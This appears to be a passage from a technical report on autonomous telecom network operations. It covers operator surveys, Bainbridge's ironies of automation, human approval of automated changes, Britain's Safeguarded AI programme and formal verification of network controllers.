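The rule assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that every undo restores the earlier state, and that the number of steps in a transaction is limited. The limit is needed because the rule compares only the start of a transaction with its end, and customers may get worse service in between. If the measure of health counts failed requests but not wrong answers, a repair that produces wrong answers can pass.

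Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two collections of problems in which researchers plant faults in a running test system. STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as the best earlier agents, with several language models. This is good evidence that safe retries make an agent more capable. However, the tests used software that engineers can restart and restore, and restoring a telephone network's settings doesn't restore the calls its customers lost.

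### Network actions with no complete undo

Some changes to a network are irreversible, and others have effects that outlast them:

| Action | What an undo restores | What stays lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a base station | Coverage, once the station is running | The calls that dropped |
| Disconnect a large number of phones | The earlier setting | The phones all try to register again at once, as in AT&T's outage |
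| Block the only management connection to a router | Nothing, until someone reaches the device another way | Time, and service in the meantime |
| Delete the last copy of a working configuration | Nothing | The version to return to |
| Install firmware that refuses older versions | Nothing | The earlier software |
| Send customers' data to the wrong recipient | The access setting | The data's confidentiality |

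NGMN wants actions that may affect service to be reversible "where necessary", but does not specify what an agent should do when an action cannot be reversed. The gate's policy could block any agent action that lacks a tested undo, unless an engineer approves it.

Operators can also prepare to reverse some of these actions. A backup lets them restore the deleted configuration, and a second management connection or a timer that restores the old settings lets them recover from the lockout. AT&T's problem would have been smaller if the phones had reconnected in groups. No preparation can restore a dropped emergency call, so operators have to check for calls in progress before the restart.

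## Why operators hesitate to close the loop

Some mobile networks have run closed loops since the early self-organizing functions, and by 2026 most operators had tried them somewhere. Far fewer have let software make most of the decisions. Survey estimates of how many vary, and the reasons operators give for hesitating are only partly about safety.

### Surveys that seem to contradict each other

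TM Forum surveyed 125 people at 80 companies for its March 2026 report. Fierce Network reports that 21% put their company at Level 3 or above "overall", up from 19% a year earlier. The consulting firm Accenture's findings were bleaker, with about 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, according to Fierce Network's *Accenture* (2026). But when Bain & Company and TM Forum surveyed technology chiefs at leading operators in 2025, 20% claimed Level 4 or 5 in "select domains".

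Two more surveys help explain the gap. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, also produced with TM Forum, asked executives in 2025 to classify their organization's current level. *Leveling Up with Autonomous Network Operations*, a paper written for Google Cloud, reports a 2024 survey by the research firm Heavy Reading that asked about each part of the network separately.

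| Survey | What respondents graded | At Level 0 or 1 | At Level 3 or above | At Level 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TM Forum | Company overall | – | 21% | – |
| Accenture | Operator | 79% | – | – |
| IBM | Organization | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Bain | Select domains | – | – | 20% |
| Heavy Reading | Each domain, averaged | 28% | 46% | 21% |

Much of the difference comes from the unit being measured. An operator with ten kinds of network task might have one at Level 4, two at Level 2 and seven at Level 1, for an average of 1.5. It would count toward Bain's 20% because of its best task, but not toward TM Forum's 21%. In Accenture's survey, its executive could answer Level 1 or Level 2, depending on how they round.

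TM Forum's and Accenture's figures are also closer than they look. If 21% of TM Forum's respondents are at Level 3 or above, up to 79% are at Level 2 or below, so the surveys may differ only on how many operators have reached Level 2. An executive could reasonably give either answer if their network has a few closed loops with fixed rules, as at Level 2, but engineers do most of the work by hand.

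The unit doesn't fully explain the difference, since IBM also asked about whole organizations and found half as many at Level 0 or 1 as Accenture did. Respondents may have understood the scale differently. Accenture's *The network that thinks for every customer* (2026), based on a survey of 250 senior executives in January and February, describes Levels 4 and 5 as "conditional to highly autonomous", which are TM Forum's terms for Levels 3 and 4. It also places most operators in the "intermediate stages", even though it found 79% at the bottom two levels.

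All these answers are self-reported, and the samples are small. In TM Forum's survey, 21% is about 26 people, some of whom may work at the same company. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so the rise from 19% could be chance.

Operators also choose which tasks to grade. According to Bain & Company, tasks tested in TM Forum's self-assessment tool reached an average of Level 3.7 in 2025, yet most operators were still at Level 1 or 2 across their whole networks. None of the 45 operators in that data were based in North America.

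The organizations behind the surveys have commercial interests too. TM Forum promotes and certifies autonomous networks. The software companies Amdocs and Pegasystems sponsored its webinar on the March report, *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026). Accenture, IBM and Google Cloud sell operators products and services for making their networks more autonomous.

### Barriers, and which ones a verifier could remove

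TM Forum asked the same 125 people what made autonomous networks hard to deploy and published some of their answers in *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*. The table compares these answers with Accenture's results.

| Barrier | TM Forum: "very challenging" | Accenture: share citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data quality | 61% | 81% |
| Connecting systems across domains | 60% | 47% (old platforms limit interoperability) |
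| Budget and competing priorities | Over 50% | – |
| Data in separate silos | 45% | – |
| No clear path to Level 4 | 44% | – |
| Skills | 36% | 49% (limited AI and automation talent) |

Accenture's respondents were more worried about people than TM Forum's: 77% called hiring AI talent significantly difficult, and 51% had trouble retraining their staff.

How important cost appears depends on how the question is asked, because respondents who rate every barrier can call most of them very challenging, while those who pick their main barriers have to leave some out. In an Analysys Mason survey summarized in Juniper's *Automating Data Center Operations*, only two of 30 large operators (7%) named lack of budget as a barrier. Operators also have to justify spending on AI agents before they can show a return. TM Forum's *Agents of Change* describes the agents' business value as unproven and investors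 as hard to convince.

Surveys contain little about who would be liable for an outage that software caused. None of the 30 operators Analysys Mason surveyed named legal or regulatory barriers, but with so few respondents, the true share could be as high as about 10%. Operators whose engineers approve every important change may also not have faced the question of liability yet. The IBM Institute for Business Value, however, reports that many domains stop at Level 3 because data gaps or "regulatory guardrails" outweigh the extra return from Level 4.

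Better figures on unexplained decisions come from companies that run their own office and data-center networks, rather than from telecom operators. McGillicuddy (2026), in *AI-Driven NetOps*, surveyed 458 IT professionals in North America and Europe for Gigamon, which sells network monitoring products. Only 31% completely trusted the insights of their AI tools, while 64% somewhat trusted them. Forty-seven percent said the tools gave false or mistaken insights somewhat or very often, and engineers noticed this more than managers did. Limited ability to audit or verify the results was a problem for 27%.

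Some projects succeeded despite frequent errors. Among respondents who called their use of AI a complete success, 30% saw errors very often, compared with 10% of those who reported partial success. McGillicuddy suggests that the fully successful organizations may be better at catching mistakes.

Operators can trust software's insights without letting it act on them. One of McGillicuddy's interviewees, a network tools architect at a large retailer, would not let AI decide on a configuration change but would let it run checks before and after one. In an IDC survey of 516 people, reported in TechTarget's *10 insights on AI adoption in network operations* (2026), 46% wanted tools that choose and carry out actions, and 41% wanted tools that only offer guidance. Respondents were describing what they would like to have, which may be more than they would switch on today.

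Operators also depend on their vendors. Bain's technology chiefs named interoperability with vendors among the most common obstacles after technical debt, meaning old systems that are costly to maintain or replace. EMA (2024), the research firm where McGillicuddy works, describes network equipment as highly proprietary and says engineers can best reach many of its features by typing commands. Engineers respond by writing scripts for single tasks. One engineer told EMA that people "make mistakes when they write 100 different scripts unrelated to each other".

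Of these barriers, formal verification would help most with unexplained decisions. If a verifier proves that a change keeps every rack connected, an engineer can rely on that without knowing why the software proposed the change. Zhang and colleagues base their reference architecture on a similar division between the part that generates proposals and the part that governs their execution. Verification could also give an operator evidence of due care after an outage, but it wouldn't determine who pays for the outage.

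A verifier would do little about the barriers that operators rate highest, because it also needs accurate data, a model of each vendor's equipment, and people with the scarce skills to write its invariants.

### What engineers told the NEMOPS workshop

In December 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees internet standards development, held a workshop on the Next Era of Network Management Operations (NEMOPS). The organizers also ran a survey and collected comments at operators' conferences. Their report, which the IETF published in May 2026 as RFC 9968, describes problems much more basic than whether to trust AI.

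Engineers said that operations teams are "at the bottom of the ladder" and the most squeezed for time and money. Most network engineers are not experienced software developers, and building tools in-house often takes years. The vast majority of smaller operators still manage their networks with typed commands and open-source tools. If a device offers only a command line, automation has to extract values from text meant for people. Engineers described this method, called screen scraping, as painful but necessary.

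Many devices only partly support standard configuration formats. Engineers who know a vendor's commands struggle to find the matching entries in the standard format. Operators also don't want every vendor's equipment to look the same, because they may have chosen a vendor for its special features. A closed loop that works across vendors therefore needs translation software, and a translation error could turn a safe decision into an unsafe command.

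Deutsche Telekom's engineers said the standard formats work well for setting up services but are not yet stable enough in operation to validate them. Fully closed loops would need better network monitoring, including devices that report changes as soon as they happen. This would also help with the stale data that caused trouble for checkers and digital twins.

Participants agreed that configurations need to be verifiable, but they mainly meant checking that devices will accept a change, which is a much weaker guarantee than a proof that traffic will still arrive. The workshop mostly discussed improving existing tools and gave little attention to adding intelligence, so its report is better evidence about everyday obstacles than about attitudes to AI agents.

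### Bainbridge's ironies

Operators who overcome these obstacles often plan to keep people as supervisors. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising is difficult. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants and also drew on aircraft cockpits, argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including the rare emergencies that the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

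Those emergencies require more skill than normal work, but automation takes away the practice that maintains that skill. Experienced plant workers could move a process smoothly to a new setting, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth. After years of only monitoring, an experienced worker may perform like a novice. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never learn those skills.

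Taking over also requires knowing what has been happening. Workers who controlled a plant manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it was running. A supervisor called in by an alarm has to act at once, with little information.

Experiments from the 1940s and 1950s showed that even highly motivated people can't stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that alarm software must do this monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when that software fails. Google encountered this problem when its monitoring software shut down its own probes during an outage.

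Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For instance, a traffic controller might keep moving load away from failing links, and users would notice nothing until the spare capacity ran out. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

Bainbridge's evidence comes from other industries, and direct measurements from network operations centers are scarce. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to identify where the ironies persist. The evidence from networking is only suggestive. A network tools lead at a large bank told McGillicuddy that packet analysis, the close reading of recorded traffic to find a fault, is "kind of a lost art", and hoped AI could take it over. During Amazon's 2025 outage, many of the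 engineers' repair tools depended on the same automation that had failed. Bainbridge had warned of a similar problem for staff who were used to computer displays and lost them in an emergency.

Bainbridge suggested letting people control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator. A network engineer could similarly make a few low-risk changes by hand each week and do regular drills on a digital twin. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the drills should teach general strategies for diagnosis as well as fixed procedures. This training costs money, and Bainbridge thought the most reliable automation might need the most training, because its supervisors get the least practice. But operators tell TM Forum that cutting operating costs is one of their main reasons for automating, and if an operator takes all the savings as staff cuts, it will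 have no engineers left to train.

### Approving 30,000 antenna changes

Requiring approval for every change would keep engineers involved, but it might not make the network safer. T-Mobile's technology chief told an industry conference that the company's automated network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a January 2026 winter storm that cut power to more than a million customers, according to Fierce Network.

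If an engineer had spent one minute reviewing each change, the reviews would have taken 500 hours. Finishing them in three days would have required about seven people reviewing at any given time, day and night. If one change in 1,000 was harmful, each reviewer would see a harmful one about every 17 hours, and people stop noticing events that rare after half an hour of watching.

A reviewer would also struggle to recognize it. Bainbridge points out that when a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person can, a person can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. A supervisor can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and she called choosing which decisions to accept on that basis an "impossible task". Careful checking also adds work. She cites a 1980 study in which people performed worse with computer assistance because they still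 made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Engineers could instead approve limits in advance, such as a maximum tilt and a minimum coverage, let software enforce them on every change, and review a sample. A random sample of 300 of the 30,000 changes would take five hours to review. If 1% of the changes were harmful, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only 0.1% were, the chance would drop to 26%. Sampling can therefore reveal a controller that is often wrong, but rare errors need an automatic gate or quick rollback.

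Planting mistakes to test engineers' confirmations might also keep reviewers alert. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because people would stop trusting the system. Telling engineers about the test might prevent some of that loss of trust.

### The cost of waiting

Supporters of automation reply that people are the greater danger. TM Forum states, without giving a count, that the "overwhelming majority" of outages result from human error during changes. A network tools director at a university told McGillicuddy that human error is always a higher risk than automation. The Google and Rogers outages don't show which is the greater risk, because both people and automation contributed to them.

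Delay also does harm. Only 26% of the executives in Accenture's survey believed their company isolates and recovers from outages quickly. One Asia-Pacific operator told the IBM Institute for Business Value that automated diagnosis had reduced the time it took to handle each fault by 20 minutes. In a trial in eastern Indonesia, the operator Telkomsel used AI to predict faults and reported 12.6% less lost wireless traffic, although its average repair time fell by only 6%.

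Whether approval is worth the wait depends on how much damage a wrong repair could do. Suppose an operator has 100 faults a year, each affecting 10,000 customers, and approval adds ten minutes to every repair. Customers lose 10 million minutes of service a year to the wait. Now suppose that one proposed repair a year is wrong:

| A wrong repair would cut off | Service lost | Approval is worth the wait if engineers catch |
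|---|---|---|
| 1 million customers for an hour | 60 million minutes | More than one wrong repair in six |
| 100,000 customers for an hour | 6 million minutes | Never, even if they catch every one |

By this reasoning, an operator should let software restart a single base station but have an engineer approve a change to the core routers, where an error can spread. Some operators already vary automation across their networks. Roberto Kung, a senior vice president at Orange, told the IBM Institute for Business Value that the company picks a suitable level of automation for each domain and sees no sense in forcing Level 4 everywhere. Orange runs one service for business customers at Level 4 because those customers demand real-time control.

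## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and the guaranteed-safe design

An operator needs to know how often proposed changes are wrong before deciding whether approval is worth the wait. The guaranteed-safe design for AI would put a proven limit on the risk of a wrong change before the software acts. Researchers developed the design for very capable AI, but mobile networks were among the first applications a British government agency considered when it set out to test the design in 2024.

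### Definition 3.1

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three parts produce together:

- World model: a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. It has to handle both risks with known probabilities and those to which nobody can assign one.
- Safety specification: a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
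- Verifier: a procedure that shows, with evidence others can check, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

Their Definition 3.1 sets a standard for each part. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a guarantee, which can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that converges with more computing. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

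Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That estimate is generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. It also stops applying if other drivers start driving more aggressively around such cars.

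A specification also needs careful reading. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of the British programme, gives an example in which the AI controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For a controller that puts base stations to sleep at night, "harm" could mean a failed emergency call that would have connected with every station on. A failed call from a tunnel that never has a signal wouldn't count.

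The formula doesn't specify the period the limit covers. If the limit applies to each night in each district, the risk adds up, as it did with the antenna shield's limit per action. An operator that ran the controller in 100 independent districts for a year could have a 97% chance of at least one such failure. The operator and the public would need to agree on an acceptable total risk and calculate the nightly limit from it.

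### From 5G beams to firewalls

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, backed the Safeguarded AI program with £59 million. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to build a "gatekeeper" workflow in which AI does much of the mathematical work:

1. AI models help experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit every change to them.
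2. A training process produces a controller that is easier than usual to verify.
3. Other AI models search for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the controller goes into use only if the proof is valid.

People have to trust the world model and the specification, but not the AI that searches for the proof, because a false proof would fail the check.

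Dalrymple named allocating 5G beams and subchannels as a possible early demonstration, along with electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. A beam concentrates a base station's signal on particular phones, and a subchannel is a slice of the station's radio frequencies. Dalrymple wanted problems that come in a range of sizes, have well-understood science and are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts. Allocating subchannels fits this description. A station assigning one of three subchannels to each of two phones has nine options, but with 50 subchannels and 20 phones it has about 10³⁴.

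The program's call for applications, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), listed three telecom tasks: allocating beamforming subchannels to save energy, managing the capacity of the links behind base stations, and planning network expansion. ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten pilot teams, who would study users' needs and draft models and specifications by hand. The most ambitious goal was for an operator in one of the chosen fields to use the workflow in practice by 2028.

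The company Net AI reportedly received first-phase funding for a project on saving energy in radio networks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main web page, does not mention that project or any telecom results. The application project it features is about drug supply chains.

ARIA changed direction before any telecom team could compete for second-phase money. By late November 2025, it had cancelled plans to give a machine-learning team £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he expected many of the abilities the team would have developed to arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools for mathematical modeling and proof.

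ARIA then dropped the planned second call for applications in physical systems and let the pilot projects run to their scheduled end. The applications were meant to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than general access through a chatbot. According to ARIA, this plan assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and rapid progress had proved that assumption wrong. ARIA considered the need for guaranteed tools most urgent in cybersecurity. Dalrymple added that information technology projects give faster feedback.

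Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient. Cybersecurity comes first, and telecom network optimization remains on the list of areas to enter as the tools mature. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. The program ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will call for applications again that year.

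ARIA attributes its change of focus to the pace of AI and the threat of cyberattacks. It doesn't report that a telecom project failed, so operators can infer little from the change about whether such guarantees are feasible in a network. The new focus also reverses a decision from 2024, when ARIA left verified software out of the applications call because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable.

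The program still involves networks to some extent. Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating the new tools was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. But proving that a firewall works as specified is a much narrower task than proving that a phone will get service.

### When can a base station sleep?

A small model from outside the program illustrates the harder task. In *Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification*, Metere, Ye and colleagues (2024) modeled three radio cells and nine phones in fixed places. They argue that developers should analyze such a model before they write an xApp that switches cells on and off.

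Each cell is operating or on standby, and the model records how many phones it serves, up to a limit of five. Each phone is on or off, and the model records which cell, if any, serves it. A cell goes on standby when it has no phones to serve. A phone that switches on joins an operating cell that is within range and has room. If there is none, the phone wakes a cell on standby, and if that is impossible, the phone has no service.

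The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, in which each change has a rate. If the rate is λ, the chance that the change happens within t units of time is

1 − e^(−λt).

In the base version, a phone that is on switches off at a rate of 0.01, so it stays on for 100 units on average. The chance that it switches off within the next 10 units is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. A phone that is off stays off for 10 units on average.

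Metere and colleagues used PRISM, a program that checks properties of probabilistic models. They asked how likely a phone that is on but unconnected would be to connect within t time units from the worst possible starting state. This probability can serve as a guaranteed minimum because the probability from any other state in the model is at least as high.

For seven of the nine phones, the minimum chance of having connected was 97% after 4 units. For phones 4 and 7, it was slightly below 50% even after 20 units. Only cell 3 can reach those two, and it covers six phones but serves at most five. When it is full, the sixth phone has to wait for another to leave. If the five connected phones each stay on for 100 units, a place opens about once every 20 units. Metere and colleagues don't say how long a unit is. At 10 seconds per unit, phones 4 and 7 could have a roughly even chance of still being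 unconnected after more than three minutes, which would be unacceptable for an emergency call.

The cells used an average of 2.27 units of energy per unit of time, about 24% less than the 3 they would have used if all had stayed on. Raising each cell's capacity from five phones to six improved both results. Phone 4 was then very likely to connect within 4 units of time, and cell 1 could sleep almost all the time because the other two cells had room for every phone. When Metere and colleagues changed the layout so that only cell 1 could reach phone 3, every cell had at least one phone that depended on it, and energy use was the highest of the six versions they tried.

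These results are exact for the model, but the model leaves out a great deal. Its phones don't move, and every link within range is strong enough. Waking a cell takes no longer on average than joining one that is already on. Phones switch on independently, so the model doesn't account for events that make many switch on at once, such as a crowd leaving a concert. Metere and colleagues also assume that a learned program can supply the rates, but they don't verify that program. They say their models aren't suitable for controlling a network.

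Size is another obstacle. In the model's code, a phone is on or off and linked to one of three cells or none, which makes eight combinations. Nine phones have up to 8⁹ combinations, or about 134 million, and 30 phones would have up to about 10²⁷. Many of these combinations can't occur, but Metere and colleagues found that the computation could become too large as they added phones and cells. They suggest sampling simulated runs instead, which gives approximate answers and doesn't suit long-run averages such as energy use.

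Developers of learned energy controllers have mostly chosen weaker safeguards that work in larger networks. *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (2026) trains a controller on both normal and unusually heavy traffic and penalizes it for violating service agreements, but does not prove a limit on how often violations will happen. In *Agentic Open RAN* (2026), an xApp proposes putting a cell to sleep if fixed tests find it idle or if a language model recommends it. The language model's recommendation is enough by itself, so the xApp can propose putting a busy cell to sleep, and a later check would have to stop it.

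*From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (2026) uses a simpler rule. A site has five carriers, each a separate band of frequencies, and one of them always stays on to provide coverage. The others can sleep when a forecast and a digital twin indicate that they aren't needed. In an evaluation on one month of operating data, the controller met its targets for energy savings (15%) and service quality. Software can enforce the always-on rule without a forecast. The rule protects coverage, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining carrier has enough capacity for every user.

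### A controller with a proven backup

Dalrymple's thesis includes a method that could provide a stronger guarantee without a proof about the entire learned controller. Before each action, a verifier checks that a simple backup controller could return the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over.

Suppose that cell A carries little traffic at night and a controller wants to put it to sleep. Its phones would move to cell B and raise B's load from 60% to 70%. The backup wakes A and leaves it on, which takes three minutes. According to the world model, B's load can't rise by more than 5 percentage points a minute:

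| Time | B's load after A's phones move | Highest load before A is back | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | 70% | 85% | A may sleep |
| 21:00 | 90% | 105% | A stays on |

The verifier has to repeat the check while A sleeps, because leaving A asleep is also a decision. Every approved step leaves the backup able to recover, so the system stays safe as long as the world model is right. The proof covers only the check and the backup, so the learned controller can be too complex for anyone to analyze.

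### How the network systems compare

Most systems in the earlier cases have some of the same parts. The last row of the table describes the guaranteed-safe design, including the backup and audits from Dalrymple's thesis.

| System | What proposes | World model | Specification | Checker | Fallback | Human role | Strength of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SON verification | SON functions | Record of normal performance | Performance close to normal | Statistics, after the change | Undo | Decide which functions run in closed loop | None before the change |
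| Google's CAPA | Programs that request drains | Capacity still in service | Minimum capacity, limits on pace | Fixed rules | Reverse a drain in progress | Set the limits | Enforces limits; no figure for risk |
| Statesman | Separate applications | Graph of switches and links | Connectivity and capacity | Test of all accepted changes together | Reject; application tries again | Choose invariants | Exact for the graph at the time of the check |
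| PACIFISTA | xApps | Profile of each app | Acceptable conflict score | Comparison of profiles | Leave an app out | Set the acceptable score | Estimate |
| Antenna shield | Learned agent | Learned probabilities | Logical rule, 10% risk per action | Search for paths that break the rule | Block the action | Choose and relax rules | Estimated risk, no margin for error |
| Aether | Engineer or other software | Digital twin | Tests that an AI agent plans | Verifier, simulator, learned model | Reject; engineer corrects | Decide on deployment | Measured detection rate |
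| Clarify | Language model | Formal model of routing rules | Description that the engineer reads | Batfish | Withhold the rule | Confirm meaning, answer questions | Proof that the rule matches the description |
| STRATUS | AI agents | None; measures health | Service no worse than at the start | Measurement, after the repair | Undo all steps | Define health | Holds if every undo works |
| NGMN's plan for agents | AI agents | Digital twin | Operator's policies | Guardrails, policy engine, trial on the twin | Rollback, kill-switch | Approve or oversee high-risk steps | Depends on the checks chosen |
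| Sleep model | Fixed switching policy | Three cells, nine phones | Connection within a set time | PRISM | None | Build the model, read the result | Exact probability in the model |
| Guaranteed-safe design | AI system | All relevant effects | Risk that society accepts | Verifier whose evidence others can check | Proven backup controller | Audit models, agree on risk | Proof or limit on risk |

None of the network systems meets the whole definition. Their specifications reflect how much risk the operator or a developer will tolerate, and nobody consulted the people who depend on the network for emergency calls.

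Of the systems that have run on a live network, Statesman is the closest to the guaranteed-safe design. It has all three parts of the design and gives exact answers. Its graph includes nearly everything relevant to the narrow claim that the planned links connect every rack, except equipment that fails after the check. Clarify's proof is equally precise but covers one rule at a time.

The antenna shield looks most like the definition because it has all three parts and a number for the risk, but that number is an estimate rather than a proven limit. The later shields, which assume the worst value in a range, come closer to a proven limit. The sleep model computes its probabilities correctly, but for a network too small to operate in practice.

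PACIFISTA and Aether predict harm but don't bound the error in their predictions, so they resemble the guaranteed-safe design only in structure. SON verification and STRATUS do their main check after a change takes effect, so they can shorten an outage but can't guarantee in advance that none will occur. CAPA enforces real limits but has no model of what users will experience. NGMN's plan could match the definition if an operator gave the policy engine invariants and a sound network model, but the plan doesn't require this.

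### Missing rules and wrong models

A system can satisfy every rule in its specification and still do harm that the rules don't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues count this gap between what people specify and what they intend among the reasons advanced AI could be dangerous. The guaranteed-safe design doesn't remove the gap, since somebody still has to write the specification.

They reply that a system can use several specifications at once, or a range that reflects uncertainty about which one is right. Ammann also wants tools that show reviewers unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Clarify already does this on a small scale when it prompts the user to say what should happen to a particular student's traffic. Network operators also have the advantage of years of failure reports, which they can turn into rules. But a report usually comes only after an outage, and it helps other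 operators only if its owner shares it.

A wrong world model is harder to guard against. In the example with cells A and B, the end of a football match could raise B's load by 15 points a minute, so that B would reach 115% before A was back. Both the thesis and its 2026 successor recommend monitoring whether incoming measurements fit the model. A monitor would detect that the load was rising too quickly, but by then the backup might be too late, because the proof that the backup could recover relied on the same model.

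The operator could instead assume the faster rise from the start. Cell A could then sleep only if that left B's load at 55% or less, so the operator would save less energy. An operator that allowed for a crowd at any hour might hardly ever let a cell sleep. One of Dalrymple's criteria for an early application was that its behavior should be predictable in principle. Traffic at a suburban site at 3 a.m. probably meets that criterion better than traffic near a stadium.

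Some effects may lie outside the model. If the backup wakes hundreds of cells at once, for example, the phones that return to them could overload the core network, much as AT&T's phones overloaded its registration systems. A model of A and B would not include the core network. Definition 3.1 requires the model to cover only effects relevant to the specification, so an operator can make a guarantee easier to achieve by promising less. Promising that every rack has a working path requires a model of links and switches, whereas promising that no customer comes to harm would require a model of hospitals, road traffic and much else.

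This favors making narrow promises about networks, provided that the operator describes them accurately. Software can check the claim that "the planned links connect every rack", and engineers can act on it. Calling the same network "safe" would encourage people to rely on properties that nobody had checked.

Another strong objection used to be that the effort of proving software correct grew quickly with its size. Ammann expects AI to change this. She points to an American defense research program in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a helicopter. AI that searches for proofs could greatly reduce the work of verifying such components. It would help less with the specifications and assumptions, which, Ammann notes, are then mainly what people have to trust. One such assumption, that the code still matches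 the design, failed in Amazon's 2025 outage.

### Configurations and programs

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves mathematically that any gate that needs checkable evidence for its approvals will either fail to approve some safe programs or approve some unsafe ones.

A network verifier can avoid this limit because a table of forwarding rules has a finite number of rules and addresses and, unlike a general program, can't carry out arbitrary calculations. If a packet returns unchanged to a router it has already visited, the verifier can report a loop and stop following it. With fixed invariants such as "every rack can reach the internet", the verifier can examine every case and always finish. The calculation can still be too large in practice, as in the sleep model.

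A gate can also block any change that can't be proven safe, which protects the network but stops some safe changes too. Pérez-Acle tried a very crude rule of this kind on small artificial systems, approving a system only if the forbidden action appeared nowhere in it. The rule never approved an unsafe system, but it approved only 71.9% of the safe systems with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

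AI agents could lose the advantage of simple configurations if they write their own repair scripts. A script in a general programming language can make its next command depend on the result of any calculation, so the gate may not be able to tell what the script will do. An operator can avoid this by having the agent fill in a fixed configuration format. If the agent needs a script, the script can run in isolation and produce a proposed configuration, which the gate checks before anything reaches a router.
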